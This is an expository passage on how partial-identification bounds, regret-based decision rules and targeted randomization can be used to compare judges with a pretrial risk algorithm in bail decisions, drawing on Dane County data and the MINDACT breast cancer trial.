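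These assumptions can contradict each other. If the three judges receive similar cases, v is at least 39 per cent, which rules out both unconfoundedness and a limit of Γ = 2. Random assignment is usually the easiest to defend, because a court can check how it distributes cases, whereas nobody can list everything a judge noticed.

A single number is not necessarily more informative than an interval. With ℓ = 1, unconfoundedness gives 4.3 points, and a sample of a million cases would give a very narrow confidence interval around it. But the three judges put the true difference between 8 and 12 points, so a larger sample only makes it more certain that the confidence interval misses the true difference.

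## What might the bounds miss about an AI that really decides alone?

Even if a county knew the hidden rate exactly, it would learn only how the algorithm's recommendations would have turned out if someone had carried them out and nothing else had changed. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the AI-alone system "hypothetical". A county that automated bail would also change what defendants know, what lawyers argue about and who hears complaints. In the invented data with ℓ = 1, the two arms together put the AI-alone risk 6 to 19 percentage points above the human-alone risk, which gives a sense of how much each change could matter.

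### Defendants who know that a machine decided

The bounds already assume single-blinding, but that assumption covers only the difference between a judge with a printout and a judge without one. To apply the bounds to an automated court, we also have to assume that people released by software would behave as they would if a judge had released them. A two-arm trial provides no evidence about this, because software doesn't decide alone in either arm. Crossed bounds can show that the printout affected outcomes directly, but not how people would react to an automated decision.

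Good blinding in a study doesn't help here, because a county that let an AI decide alone could hardly keep the system secret from defendants and their lawyers. *Triage Score* argues that blinding was especially plausible in Utah, where there was no live hearing and arrestees could not tell what the judge had seen.

Automating the decision could make people behave better or worse after release. Someone who gets a printed order instead of a warning from a commissioner might take the next court date less seriously, or might resent the court less. In the invented data, the algorithm would release 640 of 1,000 people. If automation caused bad outcomes for another 5 per cent of them, there would be 32 more false negatives, and the interval would rise to between 9.2 and 22.2 points. If it prevented bad outcomes for 5 per cent of them, the interval would fall to between 2.8 and 15.8 points. To cancel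 the judge's advantage at the lower end of the original interval, automation would have to prevent 60 of the algorithm's 125 bad outcomes, which seems unlikely.

The real PSA result is more fragile. With ℓ = 1, the estimated lower end was 2.7 points, and the PSA would release about 64 per cent of arrestees. If about 4 in every 100 of those released behaved better, that would cancel the 2.7 points.

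### Cases that affect one another

Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that a judge's decision in one case does not depend on whether earlier cases came with printouts. To support this assumption, they keep only first arrests and cite a test by Imai and colleagues that found no sign of such spillover. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues acknowledged the test may have had too little power. Dropping repeat arrests keeps the judge from remembering a defendant's old printout, but the judge could still learn about scores in general from other defendants' printouts.

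A different kind of interference appears only when a county uses the algorithm for everyone. Wang and Baiocchi give the example of an algorithm that encourages transfers to intensive care, where beds are limited. In the invented data, an AI-alone system would order cash bail for 360 people instead of 250, an increase of 44 per cent. The formulas add up these cases as if each were the only one to change. If the jail filled up, the county might have to let some people out early. A lenient algorithm would send more people to the supervision office, which could leave less time for each. The people it released would then probably do worse than the records suggest.

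### A judge who has already seen the scores

Learning from printouts affects only the human side of the comparison, since the algorithm recommends the same thing whatever the judge has learned. Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect", which compares the unaided decisions of someone who had the algorithm's help in every earlier case with the decisions of someone who never had it. The effect is positive if exposure teaches people something they can use on their own, and negative if they lose skill.

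The effect of exposure matters to a county that has never used the PSA. If exposure made the judge's unaided decisions 2 points more accurate, the algorithm would be 4 to 17 points worse than a judge who had never seen a score. If exposure made them 2 points less accurate, the range would be 8 to 21 points. The Dane County trial could not measure this effect because nearly all its decisions came from one commissioner who saw printouts throughout.

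Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They also show how randomising each case separately can misstate the value of assistance. In one of their models, people agree with the algorithm more often the more they have used it, whether or not it is right. Suppose the algorithm is right 75 per cent of the time. Its advice raises agreement by 10 percentage points at first, and by another 20 points if the person has had it in every earlier case. Each 10 points of extra agreement raises accuracy by 5 points, because three quarters of the changes are improvements and one quarter are mistakes.

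If people always had the advice, accuracy would eventually rise by 15 points. In a long trial that provides it in a random half of cases, people get only half of the exposure, so the measured gain is 10. In general, the trial falls short by

(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of cases with assistance, μ is the algorithm's accuracy and β is the extra agreement after full exposure. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 points.

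This model concerns the human-with-AI arm and assumes that unaided decisions stay the same, so it doesn't show that a skilling effect exists. Wang and Baiocchi cite an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies as a reason for concern, but they describe the evidence on lost skills as nascent.

### People missing from the trial

The bounds require a recommendation for every case. *Triage Score* reports that Utah's system could not produce a PSA for arrestees with out-of-state records that its software could not read, and the trial left these people out. Their number is unknown, though the researchers say the share was not huge.

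An automated court needs a way to handle cases whose records the software can't read. If it sends them to a judge, the difference between the systems shrinks a little but keeps its sign. If the software ignores those records, it will treat some people with long histories as if they had none, and probably release too many. In the worst case, one system would get all of these cases right and the other would get none right. If such cases made up 5 per cent of arrestees, the invented interval of 6 to 19 points would widen to between 0.7 and 23, and if they made up more than about 5.7 per cent, it would include zero.

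Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that their cases are a random sample from the population of interest. They keep only first arrests, which leaves out roughly one in six arrests from the trial's first year. An automated system would also have to handle repeat arrests. Many people who are arrested again have a charge pending, which raises their scores, so the PSA would probably recommend cash bail for more of them. Whether that would make the PSA look better or worse depends on how many of them would offend again.

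The population can also change after a trial. The one-arm interval of 1 to 19 points combined a clear advantage for the judge among people aged 30 or over with an unclear result among younger people. Suppose that half of arrestees were under 30, and that this share later rose to 70 per cent while the results within each age group stayed the same. The interval would become −1 to 17.8 points, and the judge's advantage would no longer be certain. A researcher can adjust for such a change by reweighting the groups, but only if the records capture it.

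### Charges, records and appeals

Lawyers would have much more reason to fight over the inputs to a recommendation if it settled the matter than they do when a judge can ignore it. Under the Dane County rules, certain serious violent charges automatically lead to a recommendation of cash bail. A judge who hears the defence can look past an inflated charge, but in an automated court the prosecutor's choice of charge would decide bail in these cases. If prosecutors then charged more harshly, the algorithm would produce more false positives than one would estimate from the old records.

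Defence lawyers would have similar reasons to dispute entries in a client's record. For the imaginary 30-year-old described earlier, a second missed court date changed the recommendation from a signature bond to cash bail. These disputes would make the algorithm more accurate when they corrected false entries and less accurate when they removed true ones. The bounds use records from a time when much less depended on them.

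A county would probably also let people appeal to a judge, and this could matter more than any change in the inputs. Suppose everyone restricted by the algorithm files an appeal, and the judge decides each one as in an ordinary hearing. The judge would then release the 200 people in the observed disagreements. The combined system would differ from the judge alone only by releasing the 90 people in the unobserved disagreements, of whom between 25 and 90 would have a bad outcome. With ℓ = 1, its risk would be between 4 points below the judge's and 9 points above it.

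The finding against the algorithm therefore doesn't apply to an algorithm with appeals. If prosecutors could also challenge releases, and always did, the system would reproduce the judge's decisions. In practice, many people would not appeal, and a judge reviewing an existing order might defer to it, so the result would probably lie between full automation and these extremes.

### Cash bail that prevents nothing

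The bounds could predict an automated system's risk correctly and still mislead a county if risk is a poor measure of what the county wants. Risk depends only on the baseline outcome. Imai and colleagues instead divide arrestees into preventable, risky and safe cases by what they would do under each bail order. *Triage Score* adds a fourth group, "backlash", for people who would get into trouble only on cash bail.

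| Group | Outcome on a signature bond | Outcome on cash bail | Score for cash bail under the baseline measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | Bad | Harmless | Right |
| Risky | Bad | Bad | Right |
| Safe | Harmless | Harmless | Wrong |
| Backlash | Harmless | Bad | Wrong |

Cash bail counts as the correct decision for a risky person even though it does not prevent the bad outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain in their supplement that the two approaches match if cash bail always prevents the bad outcome, because everyone is then either preventable or safe. (They swap the error rates, linking the preventable group to the false positive rate and the safe group to the false negative rate.) They call it an open question whether the approaches are connected when cash bail does not always prevent the bad outcome. The condition fails in Dane County, where 110 of the 481 people given cash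 bail had new criminal activity.

A theorem by Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, helps locate the problem. A standard loss depends only on the decision made and its outcome, while a counterfactual loss also depends on what would have happened under the decisions not taken. Koch and Imai call a counterfactual loss additive if it is a sum of terms, one for each possible outcome, plus a term that doesn't depend on the decision. They proved that with only two possible decisions, every additive loss ranks systems the same way as some standard loss.

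The baseline measure is additive. It charges Y(0) for a release and ℓ(1 − Y(0)) for cash bail. Adding ℓY(0) to both doesn't change the difference between any two systems, and gives a standard loss:

- release costs (1 + ℓ)Y(0)
- cash bail costs ℓ

Every cash bail order therefore carries a loss of ℓ, whether or not it was needed, and every release that ends badly carries a loss of 1 + ℓ. A new arrest after cash bail adds no further loss. With ℓ = 1, the total loss per 1,000 cases is 250 + 2 × 150 = 550 in the invented human-alone arm and 250 + 2 × 165 = 580 in the human-with-AI arm, the same 3-point difference as before.

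Suppose a county decided that a new arrest is equally bad after either order, and still counted a cash bail order as half as bad as an arrest. The algorithm would order cash bail for 110 more people than the judge, which would be as bad as 55 arrests. If the bail order matters for only 5 per cent of arrestees, as Danser and colleagues estimated for Dane County, the algorithm could prevent at most 50 arrests, so the judge would still be better, though possibly only slightly.

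The new measure changes the result more for the rule that never requires cash bail. With ℓ = 1, the baseline measure could not show whether that rule was better or worse than the judge. On the new measure, the rule would avoid 250 cash bail orders, which count as much as 125 arrests, and would add at most 50 arrests, so it would clearly be better. The 5 per cent is only an estimate and may not hold where cash bail usually means jail until trial. But where bail changes behaviour this little, the baseline measure makes harsh systems look better than they are.

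### What a fuller measure requires

The county's new measure depends on how the 200 people would have behaved on cash bail. Only the algorithm would have restricted them, and the judge released them all, so the trial doesn't provide this information. Under the baseline measure, these were the cases that could be settled from the records.

Koch and Imai state that researchers can calculate the difference in risk between any two decision rules if and only if the loss is additive. This result assumes unconfoundedness and that every kind of person has some chance of each decision.

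An example shows why other losses fail. Suppose 30 of 100 arrestees would be arrested again on signature bonds and 25 on cash bail. Cash bail might prevent five arrests and cause none, or it might prevent 25 and cause 20. A county that considers causing an arrest twice as bad as failing to prevent one would favour cash bail in the first case (a net gain of 5) and oppose it in the second (25 − 40 = −15). No trial can distinguish these cases, because each arrestee receives only one of the two orders. If cash bail never caused an arrest, only the first case would be possible. Koch and Imai show that under this kind of assumption, every counterfactual loss with a binary outcome can be written in additive form.

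The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil doubt that unequal weights like these make sense, because they can lead someone playing Russian roulette to prefer a one-in-six chance of death to a one-in-seven chance. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same numbers to a bail hearing. Suppose one in six people would be arrested again if released, and one in seven if given cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, cash bail prevents an arrest for 14 per cent of people and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge who gives preventing an arrest half the weight of causing one would choose release, which no longer looks absurd.

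They also prove that such preferences are consistent, provided they cover both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. This answers the objection that the preferences are incoherent, but the loss still can't be measured, because the 14 and 12 per cent figures come from assuming independence. The baseline measure avoids both disputes because it is additive.

### Two decisions and two outcomes

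With three or more possible decisions, an additive loss can draw distinctions that no standard loss can. Koch and Imai describe a judge who chooses between release, supervision and detention. The judge detains two people before trial, and neither offends. The first would have offended if released or supervised, but supervision would have been enough to keep the second from offending. A standard loss treats the two detentions alike, but a county might reasonably regret detaining the second person.

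Utah's judges had four options: release, low cash bail, high cash bail and detention without bail. *Triage Score* reduces these to two for its main analysis. Even then, whether judges did better with or without the PSA depended on how heavily the researchers weighted different harms. Giving more weight to the harm of cash bail favoured decisions made with the PSA, because judges who had it were more lenient. Changing the other weights had less predictable effects.

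Treating all cash bail as one decision also hides how much harm a false positive does, because some people pay and go home. The algorithm's 110 extra cash bail orders would therefore put fewer than 110 extra people in jail, and the harm from those orders depends on the bail amounts, which the comparison doesn't include.

Some people given signature bonds stay in jail because another authority has a hold on them. They can't commit a new offence outside or choose to miss a court date, so the records are likely to show a harmless release. If the algorithm would have restricted them, each counts as a false positive, which makes the algorithm look slightly worse than it is.

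The analysis of new criminal activity also ignores how serious an offence is, so an arrest for shoplifting counts the same as an arrest for serious assault. The interval for the risk difference would stay the same even if the people whom only the algorithm would release committed more serious offences than those whom only the judge would release. Ben-Michael and colleagues list decisions and outcomes with more than two values as a direction for future work.

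## What can be done when the bounds do not settle the question?

A county may have to choose between its judges and an algorithm while the interval for the risk difference still includes zero. It can choose in reasonable ways without knowing which is better. If it has more time, it can run a small experiment on the cases whose outcomes are missing.

### Choosing without knowing the sign

Suppose the risk when the algorithm decides alone could be anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to 10 points higher than when the judge decides alone. The data do not make any value in that range more likely than another.

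Under the most cautious rule, the human keeps deciding unless the AI would do better even in the worst case. Since the AI could be 10 points worse, the judge would keep making the decisions.

A second rule uses regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have been. The county's regret is at most 2 points if it keeps the judge, but could reach 10 if it automates. Under this rule, the county chooses the system with the smaller maximum regret, which is again the judge.

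A third rule also minimises the largest regret but lets the county split its cases at random. If a share δ goes to the algorithm, the regret is 2(1 − δ) when the algorithm is 2 points better and 10δ when it is 10 points worse. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at δ = 1/6, where the largest regret is 1.7 points. In general, if the AI could be better by up to M points or worse by up to N, then

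δ = M/(M + N), with a largest regret of MN/(M + N)

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives this formula in terms of welfare instead of risk.

| Interval, AI minus human | Human unless AI wins in the worst case | One system, smallest largest regret | Split allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to +10 | Human (regret up to 2) | Human (up to 2) | 1/6 to the AI (up to 1.7) |
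| −10 to +2 | Human (up to 10) | AI (up to 2) | 5/6 to the AI (up to 1.7) |
| +1 to +19 | Human (0) | Human (0) | None to the AI (0) |

In the second row, the first rule keeps a judge who may be 10 points worse than the algorithm, because it rules out any change that might make decisions worse, however large the risk of keeping the current system. The other two rules depend only on the interval, so they would give the same answer whichever system was already in place.

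In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) describes putting the burden of proof on the innovation as common practice but sees no intrinsic reason for it. Another drawback, according to Manski in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, is that a society that defers to the status quo may never learn how good the alternative is.

Still, a county has some reason to be cautious, since automation costs money and could change behaviour in ways the bounds leave out. It can include these drawbacks in the calculation without adopting the first rule. If they were equivalent to 1 extra point of risk per automated decision, the interval would become −1 to +11, and the algorithm's share would fall from 1/6 to 1/12.

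A county willing to assign probabilities can compare averages. If it thinks every value from −2 to +10 is equally likely, the average is +4, so it keeps the judge for all cases.

Regret depends only on the difference between the systems, so the county should use the direct bounds on that difference. In the invented two-arm data with ℓ = 1, these bounds run from 6 to 19 points, so the formula sends no cases to the algorithm. Subtracting the separate bounds on each system's risk gives a range of −10 to +35 points, and the formula would then send 22 per cent of cases to the algorithm, even though the direct bounds show that it is worse.

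#### Is a split worth the trouble?

In the first example, splitting lowers the largest regret only from 2 points to 1.7. For the real PSA with ℓ = 0.5, the estimated bounds are about −0.65 and +8.35 points. Giving the PSA 7 per cent of cases, as the formula prescribes, lowers the largest regret from 0.65 to 0.60, which would hardly justify building an automated bail system. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes an exception for such large fixed costs.

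Splitting cases between the judge and the rule reduces the largest regret much more when the interval extends about equally far on either side of zero. With ℓ = 1, based on the invented human-alone arm, the rule that releases everyone could be anywhere from 25 points better to 25 points worse than the judge. Applying it to half of all cases would cut the largest regret from 25 points to 12.5.

A random split also means that two people with identical records may face different decision-makers. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, and that Americans already accept random tax audits, jury service and draft lotteries. Courts also do this when they randomly assign cases to strict and lenient judges, though few people would call the resulting differences a benefit.

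The better argument for splitting cases is the evidence it produces. The cases assigned to the algorithm would serve as the missing AI-alone arm, and the outcomes of the people it released would let the county replace the interval with a single estimate. The county could then change the split each year, which Manski calls adaptive diversification.

His example is a school district with a new summer programme. Pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school without it, and between 0 and 4 with it. The formula first assigns 32.5 per cent of pupils to the programme. The share rises to 40, 50 and 70 per cent as yearly results come in, and reaches 100 per cent once the average with the programme is known to be 3.1 grades.

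### Following the algorithm in some kinds of case

An interval that includes zero for all cases together may exclude it for some of them. Suppose the interval of −2 to +10 points is the sum of three parts:

| Kind of case | Contribution, AI minus human | Worst-case rule | Split with the smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | −3 to −1 points | Follow the AI | All to the AI |
| Middle scores | −1 to +6 points | Keep the human | 1/7 to the AI |
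| Low scores | +2 to +5 points | Keep the human | None to the AI |

Under the worst-case rule, the county now follows the AI only for high scores, which lowers the total risk by at least 1 point. If the county also splits the middle group, its largest possible regret is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 when it splits all cases the same way.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate a worst-case rule of this kind. Let π(x) be 1 if the court should follow the AI for people with characteristics x, and 0 if the judge should decide alone. They choose π to minimise

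E[π(X) U₀(X)]

where U₀(x) is the upper bound on the AI-alone risk minus the human-alone risk. Without further restrictions, the court would follow the AI wherever U₀(x) is negative.

For Dane County, the rule could depend only on the PSA's three scores. It also had to be monotone, meaning that a higher score could never switch it from following the PSA to ignoring it. The best rule followed the PSA only when the violence flag was on and the scores for missed court dates and new criminal activity were both fairly high. Even in the worst case, this rule lowered the estimated misclassification rate, but by only 0.35 points according to Ben-Michael and colleagues, which the main article rounds to 0.4. Under the reverse restriction, where a higher score could only switch the rule from following the PSA to ignoring it, the best rule never followed the PSA.

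A gain of 0.35 points corresponds to about three people in the human-alone arm of 943. Even this estimate is probably too high, because the same cases were used to choose the rule and to estimate the gain.

The rule followed the PSA only when the flag was on because the bounds shrink to a single number there. The flag always leads to a recommendation of cash bail, so following the PSA means ordering cash bail for everyone in this group. The PSA and the judge then disagree only about people whom the judge released, and their outcomes are observed. With ℓ = 1, following the PSA is the better choice if more than half of those people were arrested again.

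The test is much harder to pass where the PSA recommends release. With ℓ = 1, data from the second arm would have to show that more than half of the people whom the judge alone restricted were harmless. Someone using the worst-case rule will therefore tend to follow an algorithm where it is harsher than the judge and ignore it where it is more lenient.

### Randomising only the disputed cases

The records lack outcomes for only one kind of disagreement, so an experiment can leave every other case alone. In the invented human-alone arm, the judge restricts 90 of 1,000 people whom the algorithm would release. The court could proceed like this:

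1. The judge decides each case without seeing the recommendation.
2. A clerk compares the order with the recommendation.
3. If the judge ordered cash bail and the algorithm would have released, a random draw gives the person a signature bond with probability one half.
4. In all other cases, the judge's order stands.

This overrules the judge in 45 of 1,000 cases, always in the arrestee's favour. In a full AI-alone arm, the AI would overrule the judge in 290 cases, and 200 of those arrestees would face cash bail that the judge had not wanted.

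The 45 people are a random half of the 90, so their rate of bad outcomes estimates the hidden rate v. Suppose v is 30 per cent, so that 13 or 14 of the 45 are arrested again. With ℓ = 0.5, the one-arm bounds ran from −2 to 11.5 points, and the risk difference is −2 + 13.5v, or about 2 points. The table shows how precisely an experiment would estimate v and the risk difference, allowing for sampling error in the other cases.

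| Cases heard | People released by the draw | 95% margin for the hidden rate | 95% margin for the risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | ±13 points | ±2.6 points |
| 2,500 | about 112 | ±9 points | ±1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 450 | ±4 points | ±0.8 points |

With 1,000 cases, the confidence interval for the difference would be roughly −0.5 to 4.6 points, which is much narrower than the original but still includes zero. About 2,500 cases would give an 80 per cent chance of showing that the judge is better.

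The saving in cases is larger when ℓ = 1. The true difference is then 6.4 points, and about 550 cases, with 25 released by the draw, would give the same 80 per cent chance. Reaching that verdict with the one-arm bound alone would take about 18,000 cases.

The draw can also show that neither system is the best choice. With ℓ = 1, releasing the disputed group is better if fewer than half of them would be arrested again. At a hidden rate of 30 per cent, releasing everyone whom either the judge or the algorithm would release would give a risk 3.6 points lower than the judge's. The algorithm's risk alone would be 6.4 points higher than the judge's, because most of its mistakes are needless restrictions. A county that compared only whole systems would reject the algorithm and miss the improvement from combining the two.

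The release probability doesn't have to be one half. The precision of the baseline measure depends on how many people the draw releases, so a cautious court could start by releasing one in five. Keeping a sizeable group on cash bail also makes it possible to compare the two groups and see whether cash bail prevents offences in disputed cases. With 45 people in each group, however, the margin of error for that comparison would be about 19 percentage points either way.

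A court could also let the judge exempt people who seem too dangerous for the draw. If the judge exempted 20 of the 90, the outcomes of those 20 would stay unknown, and with ℓ = 0.5 the interval would be 3 points long instead of the original 13.5.

In Dane County, the judge ordered cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 89 of the 943 human-alone cases. If that share held for the full 30 months of the trial, releasing a random half of these people would have added roughly 110 signature bonds, or about four a month.

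### A precedent in breast cancer

The MINDACT breast cancer trial randomised only the women whose two risk assessments disagreed. *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports its long-term results. The trial enrolled 6,693 women in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011. Each woman's risk of her cancer returning or spreading was assessed twice, once by a calculator that used clinical facts such as the tumour's size and grade, and once by a test of 70 genes.

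If both assessments showed low risk, the patient had no chemotherapy, and if both showed high risk, she had it. When they disagreed, a computer chose at random which one to follow. In the most important group, women with high clinical risk and low genomic risk, the trial assigned 749 to chemotherapy and 748 to none.

After eight years, an estimated 92.0 per cent of the women assigned to chemotherapy were alive without distant metastases, compared with 89.4 per cent of those not assigned to it. The hazard ratio was 0.66 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.92). Following the gene test would spare all these women chemotherapy but would lower metastasis-free survival at eight years by an estimated 2.6 percentage points.

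These 1,497 women were 22 per cent of those enrolled, so the same effect averaged across all patients is only about 0.6 points. A trial that instead randomised everyone to one assessment or the other and compared overall outcomes would have included the women on whom the assessments agreed, who would have added noise but no information about the effect. If their outcomes varied about as much as the other women's, that trial would have needed to randomise about 20 times as many women to detect the effect equally well.

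MINDACT also shows how long such an experiment can take. At five years, the estimated benefit of chemotherapy was 1.5 points and could easily have been due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial mainly to check that women who skipped chemotherapy did well, and 95.1 per cent of those women were alive without distant metastases at five years, above the target of 92 per cent. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* points out that the trial was too small to answer the randomised question fully at that stage.

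An exact estimate did not end the argument either. According to the same commentary, chemotherapy carries a risk of about 0.5 per cent for severe heart failure and another 0.5 per cent for acute leukaemia, which a patient has to weigh against the 2.6-point benefit. The benefit may also depend on age. Among women with the most common tumour type in the trial, it was 5.0 points for those aged 50 or younger and 0.2 points for older women. Piccart and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

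The trial is a better precedent for the design than for comparing people with machines, because a computer calculated both assessments. It also had to randomise disagreements in both directions, because a patient's outcome without chemotherapy does not show what her outcome would have been with it. The baseline measure for bail needs only the outcome on a signature bond, so it requires releases for disagreements in one direction and no additional restrictions.

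### Who would bear the risk?

According to Manski, medical ethics allows randomised trials only under clinical equipoise, when nobody can say which treatment is better, and this is essentially the same as ambiguity. Bounds can therefore help to justify an experiment. The interval for the disputed cases is the relevant one, because only those people are randomised. In the invented two-arm data, their hidden rate lies between 28 and 100 per cent. With ℓ = 1, releasing them is better if the rate is below 50 per cent and worse if it is above. The interval includes both possibilities, so equipoise holds. If the bounds had put the rate above 50 per cent, an ethics committee should refuse the trial.

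The women in MINDACT consented in writing to a risk to themselves. An arrestee would probably be glad to enter a draw that can only replace cash bail with a signature bond, but the possible victims of a new offence have no say. The draw may lead to few additional offences. If the bail order matters for only 5 per cent of arrestees, as Danser and colleagues estimated for Dane County, the draw would change the behaviour of about two of the 45 people. Any new arrests among the others would have happened on cash bail too. But the judge chose to restrict these people, so 5 per cent may be too low for them.

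A random draw that overrules a judge may be no easier to defend legally than an algorithm that does. Researchers could instead ask the judge to mark cases in which either order would be acceptable, and randomize the order only in those cases. The hearing that the commissioner called "a close call" would have qualified. Under this design, the judge would have approved every order, but the experiment would provide no evidence about cases in which the judge felt sure.

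A court could instead send a random half of the 90 disputed cases to a second hearing, where another judge would see the algorithm's recommendation and could change the order. Suppose this judge released 27 of the 45 people, and 6 of the 27 were arrested again. Between 6 and 24 of the 45 would then be bad cases, so the hidden rate would be between 13 and 53 per cent. With ℓ = 0.5, the interval for the risk difference would run from about −0.2 to 5.2 points, and its width would fall from 13.5 points to 5.4. A second hearing is less informative than a draw, but a person would decide every case, and courts already hold second hearings.

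### Automating in stages

An institution may prefer to automate in stages. It first records the AI's answers without showing them to anyone, then has staff approve or change them, and finally lets the AI handle cases alone. Institutions are usually tempted to move to the next stage once staff and the AI agree often enough.

A high rate of agreement between staff and the AI does not show which makes fewer errors. Suppose staff get 3 per cent of decisions wrong and the AI agrees with them in 95 per cent of cases. If staff are right in every disagreement, the AI is wrong in 8 per cent of cases. If the disagreements include all of the staff's mistakes, the AI is wrong in only 2 per cent. The AI could therefore make a third fewer errors than staff or more than twice as many. To find out which, the institution has to check who was right in the 5 per cent of cases where they disagreed.

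In the second stage, agreement can rise because people stop checking. In Dane County, the printout raised the judge's agreement with the PSA without significantly improving accuracy. A company might automate once its reviewers approve 98 per cent of the AI's answers, but that rate may reflect how tired the reviewers are. The outcomes from this stage are much more useful than the agreement rate. If reviewers approve every release the AI recommends, the records include the outcomes of all those releases, which is the information the bounds lacked.

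Agreement between humans and AI is also a poor guide to which work people should keep. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and asked which aspects a human should assess when a language model has already assessed them all. Human input on three well-chosen aspects predicted reviewers' scores almost as well as human input on all ten. Choosing the aspects on which human and AI disagreed most gave substantially worse predictions. If a model's scores are always too high by the same amount, they will constantly differ from people's scores, but subtracting that amount corrects them.

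Tan and colleagues tested this on human assessments that a language model had extracted from old reviews, rather than on reviewers at work, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

The last stage, in which the algorithm decides alone, creates a new gap in the records. In the invented data, the algorithm restricts 360 of 1,000 people, and the judge would have released 200 of them, 150 without any bad outcome. While the judge decides, the records include those 150 people's outcomes, which are evidence that the algorithm is too harsh. In the last stage, the algorithm would restrict them needlessly and nobody could detect it. The county would see outcomes only for the people the algorithm releases, and the county could make that record look better by restricting even more people.

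To keep this evidence, the county could send a random tenth of the algorithm's restrictions to a judge who has not seen the recommendation. For every 10,000 arrests, the judge would decide 360 of these cases and release about 200 people. Their outcomes would show whether the algorithm was still restricting people who would have stayed out of trouble.
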